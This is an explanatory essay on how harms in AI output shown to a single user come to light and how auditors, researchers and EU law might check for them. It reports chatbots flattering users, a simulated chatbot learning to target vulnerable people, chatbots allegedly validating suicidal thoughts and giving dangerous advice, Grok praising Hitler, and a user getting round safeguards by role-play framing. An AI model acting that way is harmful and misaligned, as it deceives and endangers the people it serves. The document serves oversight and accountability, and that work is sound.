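According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), early use and user feedback had made the chatbot's sycophancy clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the chatbot's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

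One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model flattered users in general, whereas the simulated chatbot of 2024 learned to single out a vulnerable 2%.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the users' reactions were positive, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

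The trial users and the people who complained were reacting to the same model. Someone who gets a compliment from a chatbot may simply enjoy it, but has more reason to doubt it after seeing strangers get the same one. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, but the change was sudden enough that regular users could notice it by remembering how ChatGPT had treated them a week earlier. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a small share of them could produce plenty of screenshots. If the flattery had increased slowly over a year, or reached only a few people, users would have had much less to compare.

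### When someone else gets the blame

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for newer iPhones, groups and summarises notifications. In December 2024, in the week it launched in Britain, one of its summaries of BBC News alerts falsely claimed that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* reports that the other two items in the summary were accurate.

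The false headline appeared under the BBC's name, so readers who later learned the truth could easily have blamed the BBC. That gave the BBC a strong reason to complain, and it could report its complaint to a large audience. Apple declined to comment and had not revealed how many users had reported bad summaries. TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself* says the number of people who received the headline was unknown.

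A similar mistake three weeks earlier had brought no such complaint. On 21 November, a summary of New York Times alerts read "Netanyahu arrested", but the article was about an arrest warrant. A journalist at ProPublica posted a screenshot, but the BBC could not verify the screenshot independently and the New York Times declined to comment. In January 2025, about a month after the BBC complained, Apple suspended the summaries for news apps.

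Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, believes that the phone itself generates these summaries. If so, Apple would probably have no copy of a false one unless a user sent it in. Smaller errors also give a publisher less reason to act. In Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline*, a blogger checked his own notifications and found that Apple's software had described an anti-vaccine lawyer as a "vaccine lawyer".

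### What families found

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and expected to find it in text messages or social media apps, according to The Shortcut's *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death*. Instead, they found his conversations with ChatGPT. Business Today (2025), citing NBC News, reports that the logs ran to more than 3,000 pages. The parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August.

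The parents who brought *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) allege that the company's chatbot validated their son's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from telling his family about them and gave him practical help in acting on them. Their lawyers write in the complaint that if the family had not searched his devices, OpenAI's role "would have remained hidden forever".

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that weekly flags rose from two or three in December to more than 20 by April. If this is right, OpenAI held a detailed record of a crisis that his parents knew nothing about. Automatic flagging was not fully reliable, though, since the complaint says the system gave the last image he uploaded a self-harm score of 0%.

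The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that OpenAI expressed its sympathy and published a blog post about planned improvements. According to Eliza Orlins, a public defender and critic of the company writing in *Objection*, OpenAI argued in court in November that the boy had broken its terms of use, that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards by claiming to be writing a character. The two sides disagree about who was responsible, but both can draw on the same logs.

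Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, so he had talked only to earlier versions. OpenAI withdrew the update in April and restored an earlier version, before the public had heard his family's allegations.

The lawsuit made it easier for others to ask questions. Afterwards, Adam's father testified at a Senate hearing, two state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued orders to seven technology companies. The Center for Humane Technology, which supports the family, lists these events in its *Litigation Case Study*.

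Orlins reports that seven more families sued OpenAI in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions that led to psychiatric treatment in hospital. Other parents sued in 2026. *ChatGPT Gave Student Fatal Drug Advice, Parents Say* (Field, 2026) covers a lawsuit over a student's fatal overdose, and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers one over a daughter with epilepsy who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a plan for reducing her medication. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a lawsuit from October 2026, almost six months after the boy's death. His parents say that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that it alerted nobody.

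A lawsuit is slow and expensive, so families are most likely to bring one after a death or a serious illness. It can also fail early. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that in a similar case against Character.AI, a judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Whether claims survive matters for public scrutiny because plaintiffs can then usually demand internal documents from the company.

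Courts can also order a provider to hand over conversations that nobody has complained about. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The sample presumably also contains some dangerous advice, but the publishers' lawyers have no reason to look for it and are not allowed to publish what they read.

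### A leaked rulebook

In August 2025, Reuters reported on a confidential Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The document was more than 200 pages long, according to Willison (2025). Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz found that the rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", to generate false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month.

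A parent who found one such conversation might have thought the chatbot had malfunctioned. The document showed that Meta's own rules allowed these conversations, which screenshots could not have proved. But it did not show how many children had had them, or whether the chatbots did everything the rules permitted.

Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta about its chatbots in September 2023, and after the leak he complained that the company had still not addressed serious questions about their effect on young people. Senator Josh Hawley (2025) objected in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* that Meta had made retractions only after the content came to light. The leaked document seems to have prompted action within weeks, after two years of general concern had failed to do so.

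Leaks can expose only what a company has written down. If training on user reactions leads a chatbot to flatter a vulnerable minority, there may be no rule for an insider to leak.

### Comparing shopping baskets

No customer of Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, could have found out alone that it showed people different prices. The method used to discover this could also apply to generated content. In September 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, asked volunteers to add the same 18 to 20 products from the same shop to their baskets at the same time, because prices can change from one hour to the next. The volunteers took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying.

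Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports five tests with 437 participants in total and analyses the 193 submissions that were complete and correct. In these tests, 74% of the products had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. When a product's price varied, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest.

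A shopper charged $4.79 saw nothing false or unusual. Instacart told retailers on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment" and described the price changes as negligible. The company bought the pricing software in 2022, so the tests could have run for up to three years before outsiders compared shoppers' screens.

The volunteers were not a representative sample of Americans. The team found that age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart did not explain who paid more. The study is therefore good evidence that people saw different prices, but not that Instacart used personal data to set them. Fortune (2025) reports that the programme was meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay.

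The study came out on 9 December. Within two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress had written to Instacart or the FTC, and Reuters had reported that the FTC was investigating. Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart still lets retailers and brands test different promotions, so two shoppers may get different discounts.

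Chatbot answers are harder to compare than prices, which are either equal or not. Two people who ask a chatbot the same question will usually get different wording even if it treats them alike, so volunteers comparing their answers would need to agree on which differences matter.

### Grok's replies were public from the start

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' posts on the social network X, where anyone can read its replies. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI introduced an update that changed how Grok answered. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the public account after 16 hours and apologised that Friday, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

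Many people collected evidence at the same time. A statement on Grok's account, quoted in Dawn (2025), thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping xAI identify problems quickly. By 9 July, Poland was planning to report xAI to the European Commission and Turkey had blocked some access to Grok, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), American legislators asked whether xAI's tests had shown any warning signs before it released updates on 14 May and 4 July. Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial after the May update.

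xAI then published the instructions it blamed. As Willison (2025) quotes them, they included telling Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to "keep it engaging". Outsiders could check this explanation against the replies they had already seen.

Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* notes that users could still talk to Grok privately while its public account was frozen. The faulty instructions concerned replies to posts, so the private chats may have been unaffected, but outsiders could not check them as they could public posts.

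Visibility was only part of the reason for the quick response. Praise for Hitler is easy to recognise, and some users were deliberately provoking Grok to see how far it would go. The disturbing children's cartoons on YouTube were also public, but they took months to attract much attention. OpenAI acted on GPT-4o's flattery in about three days, even though each conversation was private, because so many users had the same experience at once.

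### Recognising harm, disclosing it and being believed

Unless an insider or a court intervenes, a harm in content shown to only one person becomes public only if someone who sees the content recognises the problem. That is usually the recipient, who may be poorly placed to do so. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts*, a press release from lawyers for his estate, alleges that he had asked the chatbot for a clinical evaluation and that it put his risk of delusion at "near zero". If so, he sought a second opinion from the same system that was reinforcing his beliefs.

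The recipient also has to be willing to show the exchange to someone else. A conversation about debt, sex or suicidal thoughts is much harder to share than a silly compliment from a chatbot. A teenager may be hiding such conversations from the people who could help. Markey's letter cites a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. If the user has died, relatives have to think of looking at the chats and be able to unlock the phone, and they will find nothing if the user deleted the chats.

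Finally, other people have to believe the report. The man who found his face in an endless maze of mirrors on Instagram was called a liar until Meta confirmed his story. The Instacart volunteers were more convincing because researchers had watched them shop and had many matching screenshots. The Raines had thousands of pages of logs, which OpenAI could compare with its own records.

Even moderate losses at each step leave few public cases. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people. If 20% of them recognise the harm, 10% of those disclose it and others believe half of the reports, ten cases become public.

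### Harms that stay private

The known cases mostly involve harm that was severe, obvious or shared by many people at once. Small losses are less likely to become known. If an assistant persuades someone to book a hotel room that costs $20 more than an equally good one, that person will probably never find out, and wouldn't sue over $20 if they did. A million such sales would cost users $20 million.

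Omissions are also hard to notice. If an answer leaves out a cheaper treatment or the main argument against a policy, the user has no false statement to check. Users may leave flattery unreported because they like it, as OpenAI's trial users seemed to.

Sometimes the person harmed never sees the content. A landlord might ask an assistant about a prospective tenant and get a false claim that she was once evicted. She would receive only a polite rejection. The BBC could complain about Apple because the false headline carried the BBC's name and someone had kept a screenshot, but neither would help a tenant who doesn't know the claim exists.

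### What known cases can't tell us

The number of harms that became public is not enough to work out how many stay hidden, because the share that comes to light is unknown. Ten known cases would mean 100 in total if one in ten comes to light, or 10,000 if only one in 1,000 does. They would also be consistent with nearly every serious harm being discovered.

The cases that have come to light can also be misleading in other ways. The delays in the table seem short partly because a harm that takes ten years to discover cannot yet be in it. The growing number of lawsuits against OpenAI may mean that ChatGPT is harming more people, but news of the Raine case may also have led other families to search their relatives' chats. In some of the lawsuits, the chatbot may turn out not to have caused the harm.

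Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry the mark. If screenshots exposed 40 cases, lawsuits exposed 20, and two cases appeared on both lists, the same reasoning would suggest a total of

$$\frac{40 \times 20}{2} = 400$$

This method works only if appearing on one list doesn't affect a case's chance of appearing on the other and every case has about the same chance of discovery. Neither is likely here. Shocking cases attract both journalists and lawyers, which increases the overlap between the lists and makes the estimate too low. The formula would also miss most harms that recipients never recognise, because these usually appear on neither list.

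## Can content made for one person be checked without exposing that person?

Outsiders can partly check content made for one person without exposing that person, by posing as users or by examining the system that generates it. But to find out what the system told its real users, someone has to see at least some of their private exchanges. Complaints and lawsuits are not enough, because they don't show how common a harm is. To measure that, an auditor has to look at exchanges nobody has complained about.

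### How many users an auditor has to check

Suppose a system misleads a share *f* of its users. An auditor who checks one randomly chosen user misses the problem with probability 1 − *f*, and one who checks *n* users misses it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the auditor needs

$$1-(1-f)^n \ge 0.95 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

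If the problem affects 2% of users, the share who were vulnerable in the 2024 chatbot simulation, the sample needs about 150 users. If it affects 1 in 10,000, the sample needs about 30,000. The size of the service makes almost no difference, so 30,000 would be enough even for a service with a billion users.

The formula assumes that the auditor sees the problem whenever the sample includes an affected user. If such a user is misled in one conversation in ten, and the auditor reads one conversation per user, the required sample rises from 150 to 1,500.

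Reviewing more users also produces more false alarms. Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges. Among 150 users, there would be about three real cases and one or two false alarms. Among 30,000, there would still be about three real cases, but also about 300 false alarms, and someone would have to read every flagged exchange closely to find the real cases.

A single case is also weak evidence of how common the problem is. If an auditor finds one case among 150 users, the true share could plausibly be from 0.02% to 3.7%. If the auditor finds none among *n* users, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the share is below about 3/*n*.

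### Test accounts run by AI agents

A sock-puppet audit exposes no real user's private exchanges, because researchers run artificial accounts and record what a system shows those accounts. The accounts have usually followed simple scripts, so they don't behave like people. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model, GPT-4o, decide what each account did.

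The researchers wrote 14 personas from American census data and a survey-based classification of political views, and gave each persona 80 accounts on X. They left 20 of the 80 unchanged and made the others appear to X to have a different location (20 accounts), age (20) or gender (20). GPT-4o had the same instructions for all 80 of a persona's accounts, so the researchers could attribute differences in what X showed the accounts to their profiles rather than to the user's behaviour.

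The 1,120 accounts were active from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each had eight roughly ten-minute sessions a day, half in X's algorithmic feed and half in the chronological feed of accounts it followed. For every post, GPT-4o chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The team recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts.

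The table shows how much more or less common each kind of post was in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Change, all accounts | Change, left-leaning accounts | Change, right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
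| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |

Accounts received 39% more toxic posts on average, but the increase was 80% for left-leaning accounts, with no clear change for right-leaning accounts.

Averages were even more misleading for age, gender and location. Averaged across all the personas, only two of 18 effects were statistically significant, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Within single personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, when chance alone would produce about 13. The same change of profile could increase a kind of post for one persona and reduce it for another. Morosini and colleagues call the results for single personas exploratory, because each is based on 20 accounts per condition. But tests of all the personas together showed that the profile affected every kind of content measured.

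All the accounts were new, so X may have relied on their profiles more than it would for someone with years of history. GPT-4o may also react to posts differently from the people it was imitating. To avoid suspension, the team put delays between actions and gave each account an IP address that matched its supposed location. Even so, X could lock accounts until the team's software verified an email address. A platform that wanted to stop such audits could make them much harder.

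The posts on X were shared content, and the agents only had to react to them. An agent auditing a chatbot would have to write the user's half of the conversation, and the chatbot's replies would depend on how convincing the agent's messages were.

### Accounts that don't resemble the people affected

Morosini and colleagues ran far more than 150 accounts, but this doesn't mean that a similar audit would find a problem affecting 2% of users. The 80 accounts of a persona all behave like the same person. If 2% of people are vulnerable and an auditor picks 14 personas at random, the chance that even one of them is vulnerable is

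$$1 - 0.98^{14} \approx 0.25$$

More copies of each persona would make the results for those 14 people more precise, but would not cover any other kind of person. In the sampling formula, *f* is the share of affected users among the accounts tested. If the system flatters only people who mention a drinking problem, and none of the accounts mentions one, *f* is zero and testers would not detect the flattery even with a million such accounts.

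Auditors can avoid this problem if they already suspect what triggers the harm. If half the test accounts mention a gambling habit and the system exploits everyone who does, five randomly chosen accounts are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. This method suits cases where a single sentence sets off the bad advice, as when the airline assistant used a passenger's lack of money to sell her a voucher. It doesn't work for weaknesses nobody has thought of, and it can't show how many real users are affected. It is also slow if the harm depends on a long relationship, because an agent would have to talk to a chatbot for months to imitate someone who had gradually come to rely on it.

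### Records that users donate

With data donation, users give researchers a record of what they were shown. *Observing “tuned” advertising on digital platforms* (Carah, Hayden and colleagues, 2024) used records from the Australian Ad Observatory, whose 1,904 participants answered a short questionnaire and installed a browser plug-in that copied each ad they saw in their Facebook feeds. They donated 737,418 observations of 328,107 different ads, an average of about 2.2 observations per ad. If Facebook had generated a new ad for each viewing, no two observations would have matched.

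Carah and colleagues think researchers should study the order and timing of ads as well as their content. They describe modern advertising as "tuned", because the system keeps adjusting the ads it shows a person in response to their latest behaviour. A tuned sequence is the series of ads that one person receives over time. Facebook tells users why they are seeing a particular ad, but users who look at a sequence can ask why they are seeing all of these ads.

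The team drew a participant's sequence of ads as a line that moved up one step for each alcohol ad and right one step for any other ad. One participant's line rose steadily. Another's had two steep sections, where many alcohol ads had arrived close together. Two people can see the same percentage of alcohol ads in very different sequences, and someone trying to stop drinking may find ten ads in an evening harder to resist than ten in a month. The team presented the two lines as an illustration and did not claim that either pattern had done harm.

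This method could also work for content made for one person, because it doesn't require two people to see the same item. Researchers could compare how often, and at what time of day, an assistant tried to sell each donor something, even if it never used the same words twice. Carah and colleagues expect ad libraries to become obsolete once ads are no longer fixed texts. They also argue that a complete library would be too large for people to understand, whereas grouping the Observatory's roughly 700,000 ads by viewer gives about 1,800 sequences.

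A random sample of 1,904 people would be large enough to find a problem affecting about 1 in 630 people. But donors are volunteers, and people who install a research plug-in are probably more alert to manipulation than most. Someone who hides their chatbot conversations from their family is unlikely to send those conversations to a university. A browser plug-in also misses whatever people see in phone apps.

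Donors agree to give up privacy, but they may not realise how much. A sequence shows when someone is awake and what a company thinks they want. Carah and colleagues would like to know whether heavy drinkers get particular sequences, but researchers would first need to know who drinks heavily. Chats also often concern other people. A woman who donates a conversation about her husband's depression cannot consent on his behalf. Software on her device could count the sales pitches and send only the totals, but researchers could not then check the count.

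### Asking users to mark harm as it happens

*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that simulated users are a poor way to find many harms. According to Cha, most auditors wrongly assume that they can define a harm without watching real use, that members of a demographic group experience it in the same way, and that it stays the same over time. For example, someone might like getting recipes from their own culture at first but later find them stereotyped, and a test that scored the recipes only once would miss the change.

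Cha proposes that users should be able to mark a reply as harmful during the conversation and, if they wish, explain why. Their marks would affect how the system treated them afterwards. Users could also adopt, change or reject descriptions of harm written by people with similar experiences, so they would not have to explain everything from scratch. Taking part would be voluntary.

The system could instead learn more about each user until it stopped causing offence. Cha objects that this would place most of the work on minorities. A system's default behaviour tends to suit the majority, so minority users would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves each time. They could have to choose between repeated harm and giving up more personal data.

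Cha has not tested the proposal, which is set out in a position paper. It covers "experiential" harms, which users notice and feel bad about, so it leaves out harms they don't recognise, such as flattery they enjoy. Cha also acknowledges that a company could ignore the reports and that people could misuse the reporting system. If a system learns from the marks, it might also learn which users complain and behave badly only towards the others.

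Users reveal less by marking a single reply than by donating a whole history. But the report goes to the provider, so it adds to public scrutiny only if outsiders can also see it. Cha's main aim is to help users change their own conversations, not to give critics evidence.

### Leaving the reading to the provider

A provider already has most of the conversations, so it can look for patterns in them without sharing the conversations with anyone else. Anthropic described a tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. The software then groups similar summaries, describes each group and discards groups that are too small. Staff at Anthropic can see what many people use its chatbot for without reading the conversations.

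Discarding small groups protects people whose conversations are unusual, but it can also hide rare harms. Suppose a provider analyses a million conversations and discards any group of fewer than 1,000. If the chatbot encourages a delusion in 1 out of 10,000 conversations, all 100 cases disappear from the results. OpenAI sets a similar minimum for advertisers, who can target an uploaded list of email addresses or phone numbers only if it matches more than 25,000 users, according to The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей*, which summarises a report by 404 Media. If a public report on conversations had the same minimum, it would leave out any harm to fewer than 25,000 people.

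A summary can also omit what was wrong with an answer. For example, "The user asked about a medicine and received advice" would be accurate even if the advice left out a dangerous side effect.

The main weakness is that the provider checks itself. It decides what to look for, which model to use and which results to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis. An independent auditor could reduce this problem by choosing the questions, running the software on the provider's computers and taking away only the totals.

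The provider may still read content that critics can't see. The Insider cites 404 Media's September 2026 finding that OpenAI's contractors employ hundreds of people to read real ChatGPT conversations in a project called Lily. Those users have lost some privacy without the public learning anything about the quality of the answers.

### Disclosing the generator instead of its output

A provider could publish its instructions to the system, what it trained the system to achieve, and how the system performed in tests, all without disclosing any user's conversations.

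An AI system's instructions are the easiest part to understand. The airline assistant's instructions would have shown that it was meant to promote vouchers. After Grok praised Hitler, xAI published Grok's instructions, which let outsiders compare them with its replies. But instructions don't show what a model has learned from users' reactions. The chatbot simulated in 2024 learned from those reactions to single out vulnerable people, though nobody had told it to.

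In that case, knowing the training objective gives critics a better idea of what to look for. If a system is trained to get clicks, they can ask what it might do to get them, though they still won't know whether it does. X has published the code of its recommendation system, but Morosini and colleagues point out that nobody can verify it without the trained model and the data it runs on. They add that the patterns auditors look for often result from what a system optimises, and can't be seen in the code.

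Test results are useful only for the problems the tests measured. OpenAI's results looked good before the GPT-4o update because none of its tests covered flattery. A provider would need to publish what it tested and on whom. If a chatbot passes a test with all 3,000 simulated users, this supports the claim that it fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 users of the same kind, but it isn't evidence about other kinds of users.

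Disclosure reveals almost nothing private about users, but it has drawbacks for the provider. Rivals could copy its methods, and published safety instructions could help people get round them. A provider could avoid some of these problems by letting approved researchers test the version of the model that the public uses. The researchers would still have to invent the users, so they would face the same difficulty as auditors with test accounts.

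### What EU law reaches in late 2026

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders some rights to information about the largest services. Those rights will cover ChatGPT from January 2027 because the European Commission has designated it as one of these services. It is the first AI chatbot on the Commission's list, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. An outside auditor will have to examine ChatGPT's compliance with the DSA every year.

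Article 39 requires a public library only for advertisements, so an ordinary chatbot answer doesn't have to go into one, however misleading it is. The library also can't include viewers' personal data, which is a problem if the system writes an ad from someone's private history. An ad that begins "Now that your divorce is final" can't be published there unchanged if it could identify the person who received it, and a version without that line would leave out what made the ad objectionable.

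Article 39, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, also limits what outsiders can learn about ads removed because they may be illegal or break the provider's rules. The provider must leave the content of these ads and the names of the people behind them out of the library, and give the reasons for removal instead.

Article 40 provides three kinds of access to information:

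| Who may ask | What they can get | Use for one-viewer content |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission and the national regulator | An explanation of how the company's algorithms work and how it tested them | Can reveal instructions, objectives and test results, but not necessarily to the public |
| Researchers whom a regulator has approved | Data for studying serious risks to society and the company's measures against them | Could include private exchanges if privacy law allows |
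| Other researchers, including those at non-profit bodies | Data that anyone can already see on the service | Very little, since conversations are private |

The first row draws on the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, and the other two on the description by Vermeulen and Lemoine. Of the law's provisions, the one in the first row comes closest to requiring disclosure of the generator, though the explanation goes to officials.

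Approved researchers have the best chance of seeing what users saw. The Commission set out the procedure in July 2025 in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), and regulators expected to approve the first applicants from October, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises ChatGPT with the Commission, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, requires anyone who requests personal data to show that they will comply with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. That would be hard to show for conversations about illness, sex or politics. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) finds that significant legal,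 technical and organisational barriers still hold back research under Article 40 of the Act.

Researchers must also link their request to a serious risk to society. A problem that affects 1 user in 10,000 would affect about 16,000 of ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, though it may sound too rare to qualify.

It is still unclear whether these rights cover chats that don't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. They also see a case for including the chat function, because OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems" as well as from search. If regulators accept that argument, researchers could ask for data about the conversations that most need checking.

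Vermeulen and Lemoine describe a similar request that is already under way. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is using the access for approved researchers to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, take readers away from news sites. Researchers can probably answer that with totals, but a study of bad medical advice would need the advice itself.

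Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* predicts that providers of other assistants that search the web will study the ChatGPT decision closely. But a companion app with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU could influence its users more than ChatGPT does and still face none of the extra duties that apply above that threshold.

### Three ways to keep a record

Every method that uses real conversations needs someone to store them. The main options are a full archive, a random sample held by a trusted body such as a regulator or university, and a record kept by each user.

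| | Full archive | Random sample | User's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The provider or a public body | A trusted body | The user |
| What it can reveal | Rare harms and patterns across all users | Harms common enough for the sample size | Harms that users notice and choose to report |
| Whose privacy is at risk | Everyone's | Mainly that of the people selected | Mainly the user's, if someone else gets the record |

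A full archive has the fewest gaps, but a single leak could expose every user. Police, courts and future governments would also have a reason to demand access, even if the law had created the archive only to check for deception. People who knew about the archive might stop asking for help with addiction or a violent partner. The provider would have to keep conversations that users had deleted, and could no longer offer private modes such as Meta's incognito chats. Removing names would only partly protect users, because a rare illness and the name of a village may be enough to identify someone.

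A random sample exposes far fewer people. If a trusted body selects 30,000 users from a billion, each user has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of being selected. Even if it selected a new group every month for ten years, a user's chance of being selected at least once would be about 0.4%. The body would have to make the selection itself and keep it secret, since a provider that knew whose conversations were going to inspectors could treat those users better.

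The privacy objection is that strangers would read the selected users' conversations without their consent. Removing identifying details may not resolve this objection, since OpenAI objected to the court-ordered sample of chats despite that precaution. A trusted body could also make mistakes or have its data leaked. To look more closely at users in distress, it would first have to find out who they were.

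If users keep their own records, nobody needs a central store. The provider could mark each exchange with a digital signature, a code that only the provider can produce but anyone can check. Unlike a screenshot, this would let a user prove what the chatbot had said, even if the provider had not stored the conversation. But the record would help only if the user were willing to come forward, and many harms would stay hidden for the reasons they do now.

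A controlling partner, a parent or an employer could also demand to see the signed record, and the signature would prevent the user from claiming that it was fake. Users would need to be able to delete their records, although some would then delete evidence of a harm before they recognised the harm.

A trusted body could combine the last two methods by asking randomly selected users for permission to read their records. This answers the objection about consent but makes the sample less reliable. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and one in ten of them agrees to take part, compared with half of everyone else. Vulnerable people would then make up only about 0.4% of the sample, and the auditor would need about 740 participants instead of 150. In practice, the auditor wouldn't know how many vulnerable people had refused, so it couldn't tell how large the sample needed to be.
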